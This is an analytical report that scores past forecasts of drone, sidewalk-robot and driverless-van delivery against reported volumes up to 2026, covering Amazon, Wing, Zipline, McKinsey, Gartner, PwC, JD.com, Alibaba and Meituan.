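# Failed forecasts of last-mile delivery automation and their lessons for robot timelines

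## What is last-mile delivery, and how can a forecast about it be scored?

Last-mile delivery is the final leg of a delivery, from a local depot, shop or restaurant to the customer. One example is a van taking parcels from a depot to one front door after another. Since 2013 companies, consultants and market analysts have predicted that small drones, pavement robots and driverless vans would soon take over much of this work. Many of their dates have now passed, so anyone can check the predictions against what happened. The results are evidence about how far to trust forecasts of when robots will do physical work in places built for people.

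### Why the last leg costs so much

*Parcel delivery*, a 2016 study by Joerss, Schröder and colleagues for the consultancy McKinsey, found that the last mile often made up half or more of the total cost of delivering a parcel. The share has not fallen since. BCG, another consultancy, put it at 50 to 60 percent in its 2025 study of carriers and large shippers in Europe and North America.

The last mile is expensive because parcels no longer travel in bulk. A driver between two sorting centres takes a whole lorryload to one address, while a driver on a residential route hands over one or two parcels per stop. The cost depends most on drop density, the number of deliveries within a given area or route. BCG explains that as density falls, vans travel longer between stops, more deliveries fail, and fixed costs are spread over fewer parcels. Lockers and pick-up shops let drivers leave more parcels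 at each stop, and carriers estimate that delivering to them costs 30 to 40 percent less than delivering to the doorstep.

*On the Entropy in Last-Mile Logistics* (Gerrits and van Heeswijk, 2026) analyses 6,112 Amazon van routes in five US metropolitan areas. The average van carried 238 parcels to 148 stops, and 65 percent of the stops received a single parcel. The number of parcels on a route had almost no correlation with the distance the van drove (0.09). A measure of how thinly the parcels were scattered across stops had a much stronger correlation with distance (0.70). This suggests that one more parcel for a house where the van already stops adds almost nothing to the drive. The finding may not hold for half-empty vans, because all the vans studied were fairly full, with at least 150 parcels each.

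If such a round takes a ten-hour shift, the driver delivers about 24 parcels an hour. Each parcel then costs only two and a half minutes of wages, which is hard for a machine to undercut.

Instant delivery is a different business, in which a courier delivers a single order, such as a restaurant meal, within about two hours and has little chance to share the trip among customers. App couriers in New York made 2.53 deliveries an hour at the end of 2024, including time spent waiting for orders, up from 1.42 a year earlier, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Restaurant Delivery App Data*. Without the waiting time, the department's figures work out at about three deliveries an hour in both years, so couriers did not get faster. They had fewer recorded hours on call after the city introduced a minimum pay rate, and some of the earlier hours were double-counted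 because a courier logged in to two apps appears twice. At an average of $19.78 an hour before tips, each delivery cost the apps nearly $8 in pay.

So a machine that carries one order at a time can compete much more easily with a courier than with a van driver. A forecast about "delivery" omits most of the economics if it doesn't specify which of the two the machine will replace.

### The three machines

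A delivery drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a small package to a customer. Amazon's current model, the MK30, carries up to five pounds (about 2.3 kg) in a box the size of a large shoebox. At its English site, Amazon offers drone delivery to customers within 7.5 miles who have a garden, yard or driveway. It removes the option from the checkout page in heavy rain, high winds or poor visibility. Drones from Wing, a sister company of Google, carry the same weight up to six miles, according to Flying's *America’s Largest Drone Delivery Service Just Got Larger*.

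Zipline, a US company that began with medical deliveries in Africa, flies a bigger drone, the P2. According to the US aviation regulator's *Reevaluation of the 2022 Final Environmental Assessment* (FAA, 2026), it carries up to eight pounds and weighs just under 63 pounds fully loaded. It hovers at about 330 feet for about 75 seconds and lowers the package on a line instead of landing at the customer's house. The trade site DroneXL (2025) gives its service radius as ten miles. All of these loads are small compared with what forecasters envisioned. Joerss and colleagues described drones that would carry up to 15 kg (33 pounds), more than four times what the P2 can lift.

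A sidewalk robot is a small, slow wheeled robot that delivers along pavements. McKinsey calls it a droid. Serve Robotics, a US company, had more than 2,000 of them at the end of 2025. Serve's *Form 10-K*, the annual report that US law requires of listed companies, describes its latest model as having a 15-gallon bin that holds four large pizzas, a top speed of 11 miles an hour and enough battery for 48 miles. Battery range is a poor guide to how far the robot can deliver, though, because it has to collect each order and reach the customer in time. Starship, another maker, says its robots generally work within about two miles. Serve's customers come out to the kerb and unlock the bin, while remote staff watch the fleet and help at crossings or when a robot gets stuck.

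McKinsey calls the driverless delivery van an autonomous ground vehicle (AGV). Joerss and colleagues imagined it as a parcel locker on wheels. The customer gets a message with the arrival time, walks out and opens the right compartment. To take over the average Amazon round, such a van would need room for about 240 parcels, and depot staff would have to fill the lockers one by one. It is the only one of the three machines that could serve a whole street on one trip, so McKinsey's forecast that autonomous vehicles would deliver 80 percent of parcels relied mainly on vans and much less on drones.

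### Four things a forecast may be about

A checkable forecast specifies a quantity, a place and a date. "Drones will transform delivery" specifies none of these, so no future event could refute it. The place matters because a forecast for rich countries could fail everywhere except two suburbs of Dallas, and its author could still cite those suburbs as evidence for it.

Most of the confusion comes from the quantity being forecast. The least demanding forecast is of a first delivery, in which one machine brings one package to one customer. According to the encyclopedia entry *Amazon Prime Air*, Amazon made such a delivery near Cambridge, England, on 7 December 2016 and released a video of it the same month.

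A forecast of a service comes true only when the service is open to all customers in an area. A pilot, which is a limited trial with real customers, doesn't meet that standard. A demonstration is more limited still, since it is a flight or run staged to show that something works. Amazon ran a pilot in Cambridge, but it had no drone delivery service in Britain until February 2026, when it began deliveries in Darlington, more than nine years after the Cambridge flight. In the United States, the service opened in 2022, nearly a decade after Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, first announced it, according to Flying's *Amazon Delivery Drones Take Flight in Arizona With FAA Approval*.

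Forecasts of yearly volume count deliveries over twelve months. Forecasts of share divide that count by all the parcels delivered in the same place, so a large count can still be a tiny share. The research firm EMARKETER reports in *Walmart and Wing aim to reach 40 million US consumers via drone* that the two companies have made more than a million drone deliveries. In the first quarter of 2026 alone, Walmart delivered more than 3.5 billion units on the same or the next day. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one order can contain several units and *Flying* credits the million to Wing as a whole, so Walmart's part may be smaller. But even at five units per flight, all the drone deliveries to date would equal about 0.14 percent of that quarter's units.

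Forecasts of shares can mislead in two ways. First, the denominator may leave out some deliveries. McKinsey's forecasts often refer to X2C, its label for all parcels sent to consumers, whether by businesses or by other people, and a share of X2C is not a share of all parcels. Restaurant meals may appear in neither total, so anyone who counts meals delivered by drone in the numerator but leaves meals out of the denominator will overstate the share of deliveries that are automated. Second, a percentage may measure coverage instead of deliveries. Walmart and Wing aim to serve 10 percent of the US population by 2027, but that figure counts everyone who lives within range, whether or not they ever order anything.

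### Delay and ratio

Two measures are enough to score most forecasts. One is the delay, which is the number of years between the predicted date and the date the event happened. If the event has not happened yet, the delay is at least the time since the predicted date. For example, in March 2023 Zipline expected to begin customer deliveries with its P2 drone by the beginning of 2024 (DroneXL, 2023). DroneXL reported the first delivery in January 2025, so the delay was about a year.

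The other measure is the ratio of forecast to actual volume in the year that the forecast named:

ratio = forecast volume ÷ actual volume

A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exactly right, and a ratio of 10 means it was ten times the actual figure. Ratios below 1 mean the forecast was too low. For example, a forecast of one million deliveries in a year when the actual number was four million has a ratio of 0.25, an error by a factor of four. The same division works for shares. If the machines delivered nothing, the ratio is undefined, and it is better to give the forecast and the actual figure of zero.

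In an invented example, an analyst predicts in 2018 that a country will have its first drone delivery in 2019, a public drone delivery service in 2020, and 50 million drone deliveries in 2023, which would be 5 percent of an expected one billion parcels. The parcel market actually reaches 1.25 billion in 2023, and drones make 500,000 deliveries.

| Subject of the forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Score |
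|---|---|---|---|
| First delivery | 2019 | 2019 | no delay |
| Service open to customers | 2020 | 2022 | delay of 2 years |
| Volume in 2023 | 50 million | 500,000 | ratio of 100 |
| Share of parcels in 2023 | 5 percent | 0.04 percent | ratio of 125 |

The analyst correctly predicted the exact year in which drone delivery began. But a depot manager who relied on the same forecast to cut the order for new vans by 5 percent would have been short of vans. A verdict on the forecast therefore means little unless it specifies which row it refers to.

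How late is the volume forecast? That depends on growth. If the actual volume multiplies by a factor *g* each year, then

delay ≈ ln(ratio) ÷ ln(*g*)

If deliveries double every year, a ratio of 100 takes 6.6 years to close, and the country reaches 50 million in 2030, seven years late. If they grow by 30 percent a year, it takes about 17.5 years. A forecast can therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred but only a few years early if growth is very fast, which is why it helps to report both measures. The formula assumes constant growth, so its answer is itself a forecast. In 2026, an observer could say only that the original forecast for this country was at least three years early.

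### Targets, conditions and "could"

Many of the best-known statements about delivery robots, including company targets, are not plain forecasts. A company knows its own plans better than outsiders do, but it also has investors and future customers to impress, and it tends to set targets for things within its control. Serve Robotics planned to have 2,000 robots in the field by the end of 2025 and reported that it deployed the 2,000th in mid-December. That is a real success, though the target measured robots deployed rather than deliveries made. In a standard legal notice in its annual report, the company also discusses its use of "expect", "plan", "could" and similar words, and tells investors not to rely on such statements "as predictions of future events". It still seems fair to score targets, since other people rely on them, but separately from the forecasts of analysts who were trying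 to say what was likely.

Conditional forecasts are harder to score. Joerss and colleagues wrote that drones would carry roughly 13 percent of X2C parcels if fast drone delivery in rural areas proved feasible. Read strictly, such a forecast goes untested if its condition is never met. But if the forecasters also predicted that the condition would be met, the combined forecast is unconditional and can be scored like any other. Joerss and colleagues did this for some of their conditions. They made their picture of the future depend on new regulation, then predicted that the regulatory obstacles would fall within ten years. They also stated in the chapter's title, without any condition, that the vision would become reality within the next ten years.

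The word "could" gives a forecast the most protection from being proved wrong. An issue of *The Next Normal*, a McKinsey series, put the world's parcels in 2020 at more than 100 billion and added that the number "could double by 2030". This forecast specifies a quantity, a date and a place (the whole world), but it will remain true whether the number of parcels doubles, stays flat or halves, because it only asserts that doubling is possible. One can still compute a ratio for the number, as long as the score includes a note that the author never committed to it. The note is easy to lose, because people often repeat the figure and date in a business plan or a headline without the "could".

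## What was predicted, by whom and for when?

### Amazon and its rivals

The forecast that first drew wide attention to delivery drones was also worded as a possibility. On 1 December 2013, Jeff Bezos showed the American television interviewer Charlie Rose a small drone with eight rotors. In the transcript, 60 Minutes' *Amazon's Jeff Bezos looks to the future* (2013), Bezos says the drones could carry objects weighing up to five pounds (2.3 kg), which covered 86 percent of the items Amazon delivered. They could deliver within half an hour, and might serve a ten-mile radius around a warehouse. Rose asked whether the "years" of remaining work meant five or ten. Bezos ruled out anything before 2015, the earliest that the US aviation regulator, the FAA, could issue rules, and called even that date "probably a little optimistic". He then estimated: "could it be, you know, four, five years? I think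 so." That makes the forecast due between December 2017 and December 2018.

Bezos hedged the date. He called the drones an R&D project and told Rose, "I don't want anybody to think this is just around the corner." He did not hedge the outcome, saying "It will work, and it will happen". He forecast the start of a service, presumably in the United States, since he tied it to the FAA, but he gave no number of deliveries or customers. His remark that in urban areas the drones could cover "very significant portions of the population" was about their range.

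Coverage on the first day kept Bezos's hedges. *Amazon aims for drone delivery* (Dillow, 2013) repeated both the 2015 date and the estimate of four to five years, and added two reasons for doubt: operators had to keep their drones in sight, and small drones' batteries lasted about half an hour. More than eight years later, Soper and Day (2022) wrote in Bloomberg's *Overpromised and underdelivered* that Bezos had "pledged to fill the skies with a fleet of delivery drones". Bezos said nothing that strong in the transcript, so anyone who scores the pledge is scoring a forecast he did not make on the programme.

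In June 2019 Amazon gave a nearer but vaguer date. Its *A drone program taking flight*, which accompanied the launch of a new drone at a conference in Las Vegas, said the company expected to be "delivering packages via drone to customers within months". If that means within twelve months, the forecast was due by June 2020. According to Soper and Day, Jeff Wilke, who ran Amazon's consumer business, had wanted to announce a firmer deadline, with deliveries beginning by the end of 2019. People who attended a meeting with Wilke told the reporters that the drone team knew this was unrealistic but did not dare to tell him.

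The drone's specification changed less than the predicted dates did. The new drone still carried up to five pounds and still had to arrive within 30 minutes. Amazon advertised flights of up to 15 miles, compared with Bezos's ten, but the 15 miles probably covered the whole trip out and back. Soper and Day put the drones' reach at about seven miles from the delivery station.

Amazon's internal targets were much more modest. The documents that Soper and Day saw set goals of 2,500 test flights for 2021 and 12,000 for 2022, none of which had to reach a customer. In January 2023, just after the service opened in one town in California and one in Texas, the company was aiming for 10,000 deliveries by the end of the year, according to Daleo of *Flying* magazine. That is about 27 a day across both towns. Soper and Day had themselves predicted in April 2022 that it would be "years" before the FAA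 approved commercial drone deliveries. Amazon was delivering to customers in both towns by the end of that December.

Nine months after setting the 10,000 target, Amazon announced one 50,000 times as large. David Carbon, the head of its drone business, told an audience in Seattle on 18 October 2023 that drones would deliver 500 million packages a year by the end of the decade. Daily Hive's *Amazon to use drones to deliver 500 million packages annually by 2030* (2023) compares this with the eight billion packages that Amazon delivered in 2022. The target is about 6 percent of that total, and will be a smaller share if Amazon's deliveries grow. Carbon also promised service in Britain and Italy by the end of 2024, and delivery within 60 minutes of an order, twice the 30 minutes that Bezos had given.

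Amazon's stated commitment to delivering 500 million packages by drone varies by speaker. The company has called the figure a "long-term vision". In Kalkine Media's *Amazon Aussie exec reveals drone plans*, Carbon says that "we want to send 500 million packages by the end of the decade" and that the company is designing for that number. By April 2026, Andy Jassy, who succeeded Bezos as chief executive, was telling shareholders that the drone business "expects to deliver half a billion packages by the end of this decade", as Fortune (2026) reports.

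Jassy used a stronger verb but didn't say "annually". Read literally, his forecast comes true if all the flights up to the deadline add up to 500 million, which is an easier target than 500 million a year. If deliveries doubled every year, the running total would reach 500 million when the yearly figure was only about 250 million. The deadline is also ambiguous, because some people end the decade in December 2029 and others in December 2030.

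Amazon's rivals also set dates. In November 2015, David Vos, who led Google's drone project, told an air traffic control convention, "Our goal is to have commercial business up and running in 2017." According to the BBC's *Google plans drone delivery service for 2017*, Google gave no details of the drones or the packages. The goal didn't include a location or a minimum size for the business, so one paying customer anywhere might have satisfied it.

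Walmart was more specific in May 2022. It planned to have 34 drone sites by the end of the year, run with DroneUp and within reach of four million households in six states. In *We're bringing the convenience of drone delivery to 4 million U.S. households* (2022), Walmart says this network provides "the ability to deliver over 1 million packages by drone in a year". The number of sites is a target with a deadline, but the million packages are a capacity, which Walmart could have without receiving any orders. To use it in full, each site would have to send out about 81 packages a day, or nearly seven an hour during the 12 hours when customers could order.

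### McKinsey's 80 percent

In September 2016, Joerss and colleagues made a forecast for McKinsey that went far beyond any company target. They predicted that within ten years autonomous vehicles would deliver 80 percent of all parcels and close to 100 percent of parcels sent to consumers (X2C). People would deliver the remaining 20 percent or so, mainly to large businesses that receive many parcels at once, along with groceries, because customers would still want someone to carry crates up the stairs.

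The forecast covered countries where labour cost more than about 10 to 12 euros an hour, which the consultants took to mean roughly the whole developed world. Elsewhere, they expected low wages to prevent any major change for five to ten years.

McKinsey's 80 percent includes drones among its autonomous vehicles but refers mostly to driverless vans with lockers. Joerss and colleagues gave drones only about 13 percent of X2C parcels, all in rural areas, and bicycle couriers about 2 percent. That leaves around 85 percent for the vans, or a little less after subtracting groceries. *How customer demands are reshaping last-mile delivery*, the short version on McKinsey's website, lists vans, drones and bicycle couriers as the three models likely to dominate, but gives no separate share for vans or drones.

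To get the 13 percent figure, McKinsey first surveyed more than 4,700 people in China, Germany and the United States, asking them to choose among delivery options at different prices. About 70 percent wanted the cheapest home delivery, 23 percent would pay extra for same-day delivery, 5 percent for a guaranteed time window and 2 percent for instant delivery. McKinsey then assigned a machine to each type of order. In towns and villages with fewer than 50,000 inhabitants, it expected drones to carry all same-day and time-window orders because vans would be too slow or too expensive.

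About half of the same-day demand came from cities. If time-window orders split the same way, the rural halves add up to 12.5 to 14 percent of X2C parcels, which matches the published figure. The drone forecast therefore assumed that people would buy what they had chosen in a survey, that sellers could get goods ready on the same day, and that each of these rural orders would fit on a drone.

Joerss and colleagues thought that long-distance drones would be impractical in cities because they would need at least two square metres to land on, which few urban customers could offer. They also noted that more than 5 percent of parcels weigh between 15 and 30 kg, too much even for the larger drones they had in mind, so a carrier with drones would need a second network for heavier parcels.

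In Germany, 13 percent of X2C parcels meant about 500 million drone deliveries in 2025, or roughly a tenth of the five billion parcels that McKinsey thought the country might handle by then. For the United States, McKinsey instead estimated the number of drones needed in 2025, at about 250,000. It expected 50 to 60 million regular and time-window parcels a day in the US, which it took to be 75 percent of all X2C parcels. If drones carried 13 percent of all US X2C parcels, they would make nine to ten million deliveries a day, or about 35 to 42 per drone. McKinsey did not publish this daily figure, and it is only a rough estimate because the rural share may differ between the two countries.

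Joerss and colleagues vary in how confident they are about timing. Their boldest forecast is in the chapter title, where the whole vision becomes a reality within ten years. Inside that chapter, they write only that rules allowing wide use of autonomous vehicles seem "likely to evolve over the next decade", and in the executive summary they see little to suggest that the transformation "will not kick in" by then. If the transformation only has to kick in, a few busy pilots in 2026 would be enough and the forecast could hardly fail, whereas the vision in the chapter title requires the machines to have 80 percent of the market by September 2026.

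The stricter reading seems fairer. The consultants said they were not clairvoyant, but they called the developments "very likely" and urged companies to act at once or lose their chance in the market. That makes little sense if they expected the developments only to have begun by 2026.

They were much less hopeful about sidewalk robots. They called instant delivery the hardest part of the market to predict, but thought bicycle couriers would probably win it unless the robots could travel at 30 km/h instead of 5 or became two to three times cheaper to run. At 30 km/h, the robots would have to use the road instead of the sidewalk, and they saw no sign of anyone building such a machine.

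### Forecasts of drones and deliveries worldwide

Gartner (2019), a technology research firm, forecast how many drones manufacturers would ship worldwide each year for retail deliveries: 12,900 in 2019, 24,900 in 2020, 44,400 in 2021, 75,100 in 2022 and 122,000 in 2023. Shipments would grow by about 75 percent a year and total about 279,000 over the five years. The forecast covers only shipments, so an unused drone counts as much as one that makes deliveries every day.

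Gartner was also fairly cautious. Its analysts expected construction firms to buy four times as many drones as retailers in 2023. They called retail "a longer-term opportunity" because of regulation and the difficulty of coordinating flights over populated areas, and thought most of the growth would come after 2023. In early 2017 the firm was even more sceptical, expecting deliveries to make up less than 1 percent of the commercial drone market by 2020, according to Fortune (2017).

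Gartner's tone changed in May 2020, during the first months of the pandemic. *Cities should prepare for an increase in delivery drones* (Wray, 2020) reported that more than a million drones "could be carrying out retail deliveries" by 2026, up from 20,000 at the time. Smart Cities Dive, another trade publication, covered the same research but presented the figure as a prediction rather than a possibility, writing that a million drones "will be running retail deliveries by 2026". It also reported that Gartner's analysts expected the regulatory obstacles to be largely gone by 2025, and warned that companies would have to start investing immediately to reach the million.

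One Gartner number counts drones shipped in a year and the other counts drones in use, but the two are compatible. If shipments had kept growing by 75 percent a year after 2023, manufacturers would have shipped about 1.5 million retail drones in total by the end of 2026, and a million of them could still have been in use. The forecast of a million drones in use may therefore add little beyond three more years of the same growth.

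McKinsey returned to the subject in early 2022, when its *Drone delivery* (2022) projected nearly 1.5 million drone deliveries worldwide that year, about three times its estimate for 2021. The figure includes vaccines and blood as well as burgers, so it is broader than last-mile delivery to consumers. McKinsey's analysts estimated that drones were then making more than 2,000 deliveries a day. Reaching 1.5 million required an average of about 4,100 a day over the year, and with steady growth the daily figure would have had to roughly triple by December. The analysts believed that growth was accelerating every week. They left the longer term open and wrote that drones might disrupt global logistics or remain "limited to isolated applications".

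The longest of these forecasts is PwC's *Drone Deliveries* (2024), written by a unit of the professional services firm that also advises companies on using drones. It covers deliveries from businesses to consumers worldwide and excludes emergency and industrial flights. It forecasts 5 million deliveries in 2024, 8 million in 2025, 13 million in 2026, 22 million in 2027, 36 million in 2028 and 59 million in 2029. Growth of about 66 percent a year brings the total to 808 million in 2034, when each delivery is forecast to cost about $2. Because the forecast gives yearly figures, observers can check it long before 2034, unlike most of the others.

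The forecast's starting point is uncertain, however. In most of the report, PwC puts deliveries in 2024 at 5 million, or about 14,000 a day. But in the chapter on the industry's history, it estimates just over 1 million for 2023 and expects 2 million for 2024. At the same growth rate, 2 million deliveries in 2024 would grow to about 320 million in 2034, less than half the headline figure.

PwC also estimates that drones could in principle take over 389 billion deliveries in 2034, about 480 times the number it expects them to make. Quoting the larger figure as a forecast would greatly overstate PwC's prediction. The same report mentions a near-term target from Manna, which delivers by drone in a suburb of Dublin and was aiming for more than a million deliveries by the end of 2024.

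### Sidewalk robots and Chinese networks

On 30 April 2018 the sidewalk-robot maker Starship Technologies (2018) announced that it planned to deploy more than 1,000 robots by the end of the year. Its chief executive, Ahti Heinla, spoke of distributing "thousands of robots across campuses around the world by 2019". At the time the company had a commercial service delivering food and coffee on a software firm's campus in California, and pilots in five countries.

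In August 2019, Starship Technologies (2019) planned to serve 100 university campuses within 24 months. This was a step towards offering its service to more than a million students, a goal for which it gave no date. The company had just completed its 100,000th delivery, but it set no public target for deliveries in either announcement.

In April 2017 Richard Liu, chief executive of the Chinese online retailer JD.com, said that the company would open 150 drone sites in Sichuan province within three years and that drone delivery would help cut freight costs by 70 percent. According to China Daily's *JD.com to build 150 operation sites for drone delivery in SW China* (2017), JD.com already had drones that could carry 50 kg and was working on ones that could carry 500 kg. The drones were partly meant to carry goods out of remote mountain areas, so that the goods could reach shoppers anywhere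 in China within 24 hours. Most of that journey comes before the last mile, so even a complete network would be weak evidence about delivery to the door.

Dou (2017), *JD.com, Sichuan to Set Up 185 Drone Airports*, reported that by July 2017 the plan had grown to 185 "drone airports". Business Insider's *One of China's biggest online retailers* gives a three-year deadline for them, so they were due around the end of 2020. Liu also said at the July event that artificial intelligence would probably let the company hold its workforce steady or even cut it from more than 140,000 to 80,000, though he gave no year. In early 2018, according to KrASIA's *From four-wheeler to propeller, JD in pursuit of unmanned logistics network*, Liu was talking about more than 10,000 airports that would connect every village in China, apparently with no due date.

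Alibaba, JD.com's main rival, chose a ground robot, the Xiaomanlv ("small donkey"), which collects parcels from local stations of Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics company. It carries about 50 packages and uses pavements and bicycle lanes, according to Alizila's *China Insights*, so it falls between a sidewalk robot and a driverless van. In June 2021 Alibaba planned to have 1,000 of these robots within a year. Alizila, the company's own news site, reported the plan as if it had already happened, under the headline *Alibaba Deploys 1,000 Delivery Robots As E-Commerce Booms in China* (2021). Three months later Alibaba had just over 200 robots and expected to reach 1,000 by March 2022, according to Pandaily's *Alibaba's Self-driving Robots Deliver Over One Million Orders* (2021).

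The September announcement also contained a much larger target. Chou (2021), writing for Alibaba, reported that the company expected to expand from 200 robots to 10,000 over three years. Pandaily adds that this would raise capacity to a million packages a day, or 100 per robot. That is a fifth of the 500 a day that Alibaba gave as one robot's capacity, but far more than the robots had delivered so far. They had delivered about a million packages in their first year, which is 14 per robot per day if all 200 worked throughout. The true average was probably higher, since the fleet must have been smaller at the start. The target therefore required 50 times as many robots, each delivering perhaps seven times as many packages.

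Chinese carriers handled more than 40 billion parcels between the start of 2021 and 1 June, according to Alizila. At that rate, even a million robot deliveries a day would have been only about 0.4 percent of the national total.

### The forecasts by date

The table lists the main forecasts in the order they were made. Where a forecaster named only a year, the due date is the end of that year, which is the most lenient reading.

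| Made | Forecaster | Forecast and scope | Due | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2013 | Jeff Bezos, Amazon | Start of half-hour drone delivery, presumably in the US | Dec 2017 to Dec 2018 | "could", "I think so" |
| Nov 2015 | David Vos, Google | Commercial drone delivery business, no place given | End of 2017 | Goal |
| Sept 2016 | Joerss and colleagues | Autonomous vehicles deliver 80% of all parcels and nearly all X2C parcels in developed countries | Sept 2026 | "will", if regulation changes |
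| Sept 2016 | Joerss and colleagues | Drones deliver about 13% of X2C parcels, all in rural areas; about 250,000 drones in the US | 2025 | Conditional on feasibility |
| Apr 2017 | Richard Liu, JD.com | 150 drone sites in Sichuan | Apr 2020 | Plan |
| July 2017 | Richard Liu, JD.com | 185 drone airports in Sichuan | About the end of 2020 | Plan |
| Apr 2018 | Starship Technologies | More than 1,000 sidewalk robots; thousands on campuses worldwide | End of 2018; end of 2019 | Plan |
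| June 2019 | Amazon | Drone deliveries to customers "within months" | June 2020 at the latest | Expectation |
| Aug 2019 | Starship Technologies | Service on 100 university campuses | Aug 2021 | Plan |
| Dec 2019 | Gartner | 122,000 retail drones shipped worldwide in the year | 2023 | Forecast |
| May 2020 | Gartner | More than a million drones making retail deliveries | End of 2026 | "could" |
| June and Sept 2021 | Alibaba | 1,000 delivery robots in China | March 2022 in the later version | Plan |
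| Sept 2021 | Alibaba | 10,000 robots in China, with capacity for a million packages a day | Sept 2024 | Expectation |
| Early 2022 | McKinsey | Close to 1.5 million drone deliveries worldwide in the year | 2022 | Projection |
| May 2022 | Walmart | 34 drone sites in six US states, with capacity for a million packages a year | End of 2022 | Plan for sites; capacity for packages |
| Jan 2023 | Amazon | 10,000 drone deliveries from two US sites | End of 2023 | Internal target |
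| Oct 2023 | David Carbon, Amazon | Drone delivery in Britain and Italy | End of 2024 | Plan |
| Oct 2023 | David Carbon, Amazon | 500 million drone packages a year | End of 2030 at the latest | "vision", later "expects" |
| 2024 | PwC | Drone deliveries to consumers worldwide: 5 million in 2024, 13 million in 2026, 808 million in 2034 | Each year to 2034 | Projection |
| 2024 or earlier | Manna | More than a million drone deliveries | End of 2024 | Aim |

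## How many deliveries do machines make, and how far off were the forecasts?

Most figures for automated deliveries come from the companies that make the deliveries. These companies typically announce that they have made "more than" some round number since the service began, so estimating one year's volume means subtracting an older total from a newer one. The estimates are rough because both totals are rounded, but they are accurate enough to show whether a forecast was off by a factor of 2 or 200.

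### Drone deliveries worldwide

McKinsey's *Commercial drone deliveries are demonstrating continued momentum in 2023* (2023) estimates that drones delivered almost 875,000 packages worldwide in 2022, over 80 percent more than in 2021. That implies a little under 490,000 packages in 2021.

This also shows that McKinsey's early 2022 forecast of nearly 1.5 million deliveries that year was about 70 percent too high. That error is small compared with others in this field, but the forecast was for less than twelve months ahead. Assuming no growth from the rate at the time, about 2,000 a day, would have given a forecast of about 730,000 for the year, which was a sixth too low.

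The ratio of forecast to actual deliveries is also a weak basis for estimating the delay, because growth rates change. If deliveries had kept growing by 80 percent a year, the gap would have closed in about eleven months. But McKinsey counted about 500,000 deliveries in the first half of 2023 and projected slightly more than a million for the full year, so growth had slowed to perhaps 15 or 20 percent. Worldwide deliveries probably did not reach 1.5 million a year until 2024 at the earliest.

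Healthcare, rather than shopping, accounted for 45 percent of these drone deliveries in 2022 and 54 percent in the first half of 2023. Africa's share of the world total rose to 32 percent in those six months. North America's share was 15 percent, or about 75,000 deliveries, which is roughly 400 a day.

The sources give different figures for 2024, and PwC itself gives two, 5 million and 2 million. Differences in definition can't explain why the higher figure is so high, because PwC covers fewer kinds of flight than McKinsey. The 5 million is probably the output of a market model rather than a count, since PwC labels it "realised market potential".

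The figure of 5 million drone deliveries in a single year is very hard to believe. In January 2026, Zipline had just passed two million deliveries in its whole history, and Daleo reported that this was more than all other drone operators combined. If so, drones had made at most about four million deliveries in total.

The comparison is a little too strict, though. McKinsey's figures for 2021 to 2023 add up to about 2.4 million, which would leave only about 1.6 million for 2024 and 2025 combined. Perhaps the comparison missed some operators, or McKinsey counted several packages where a company would count one delivery. A cautious estimate for 2024 and 2025 is one to two million deliveries a year.

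### The largest drone operators in 2026

| Operator | Total since launch | As of | Recent volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipline | Over 2.5 million | July 2026 | Over 1 million in Dallas-Fort Worth alone, January to early November 2026 |
| Wing | "Well over" 1 million | June 2026 | Over 650,000 between September 2023 and June 2026 |
| Meituan | Over 1.1 million | November 2026 | About 360,000 since the end of 2025 |
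| Amazon | No total announced | August 2026 | "Hundreds of thousands" from January to mid-August 2026 |

Zipline's growth is the steepest. Zipline (2026) announced its two-millionth delivery on 21 January. By mid-July the total was over 2.5 million, including a million from the previous twelve months (Popa, 2026, *Zipline is launching healthcare drone delivery with Cleveland Clinic*). In early November the company said it had made more than a million deliveries this year in the Dallas-Fort Worth area alone (Dina, 2026, *Zipline nearly triples its value to $21.5bn as Walmart adds 300 sites*).

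By these totals, deliveries accelerated sharply. Zipline's worldwide total grew by only about half a million between January and July, so at least about 450,000 of the Texas deliveries must have come after mid-July. That is at least 4,000 a day in one metropolitan area, about ten times the rate for all of North America three years earlier.

Walmart's drone programme has made more than two million deliveries, according to *Walmart Expands Nation's Largest Retail Drone Delivery Operation* (Ohlemeier, 2026). Adding this figure to Wing's and Zipline's totals would double-count deliveries, because both companies fly for Walmart and count the same packages. Walmart also agreed to add 300 Zipline sites under a multi-year deal. The two companies ran 21 at the time, according to Dina.

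Wing's growth has been less steady. According to PwC, it took three years to reach 100,000 deliveries, in August 2021, and only seven months to make the next 100,000. Extrapolating from that growth would have produced too high a forecast, because the next 150,000 took about a year and a half and monthly volume fell by roughly 40 percent. Volume has since recovered. sUAS News' *Wing and Walmart name seven new markets for drone delivery service* (2026) gives a total of "well over one million" for June 2026, which implies an average of at least 20,000 a month since September 2023.

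Meituan, the Chinese food delivery company, had made 740,000 drone deliveries by the end of 2025 and more than 900,000 by 21 May 2026, according to RFID世界网's trade-site article *外卖员将迎来失业潮* (2026). *美团三季度营收1156亿元，“无人机外卖”加速出海* (秦, 2026) puts the total at over 1.1 million by late November. Meituan therefore made a little over 30,000 drone deliveries a month throughout the year, or about 1,100 a day. At the speed of New York's app couriers, 55 people working eight-hour days could make the same number.

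Some of Meituan's orders are not meals either. IT之家's *美团无人机低空物流配送服务累计完成订单超100万单* (2026) reports that Meituan's drones have carried more than 810,000 medical samples and medicines. One flight can carry many samples, so we can't tell from this figure how many orders were medical.

Companies' claims about their own rank are not very reliable. In May, Meituan said its 900,000 orders made it second in the world, behind only Zipline, but Wing reported well over a million the following month. If Meituan was wrong only about Wing, then Manna, the Irish operator that aimed to pass a million by the end of 2024, still had not reached that target a year and a half later.

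For 2026, Zipline's one million deliveries in Texas, at least 200,000 by Amazon and 360,000 by Meituan add up to about 1.6 million. That sum leaves out Wing, the smaller operators, Zipline's flights outside Texas and Amazon's flights since August. Estimating the missing deliveries from recent rates gives a worldwide total of 2.5 to 4.5 million for the year. Even the low end is well above the estimate for 2025, and most of the growth came from the United States.

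### Amazon's eleven sites

On 19 August 2026, Amazon announced that its drones would reach nearly 500 US cities and towns by the end of the year, six times as many as it served then. Greenawalt (2026), in *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities*, also reports "hundreds of thousands" of packages so far that year and "thousands" of deliveries a day. Amazon was flying from 11 US sites in seven states, each covering about 175 square miles.

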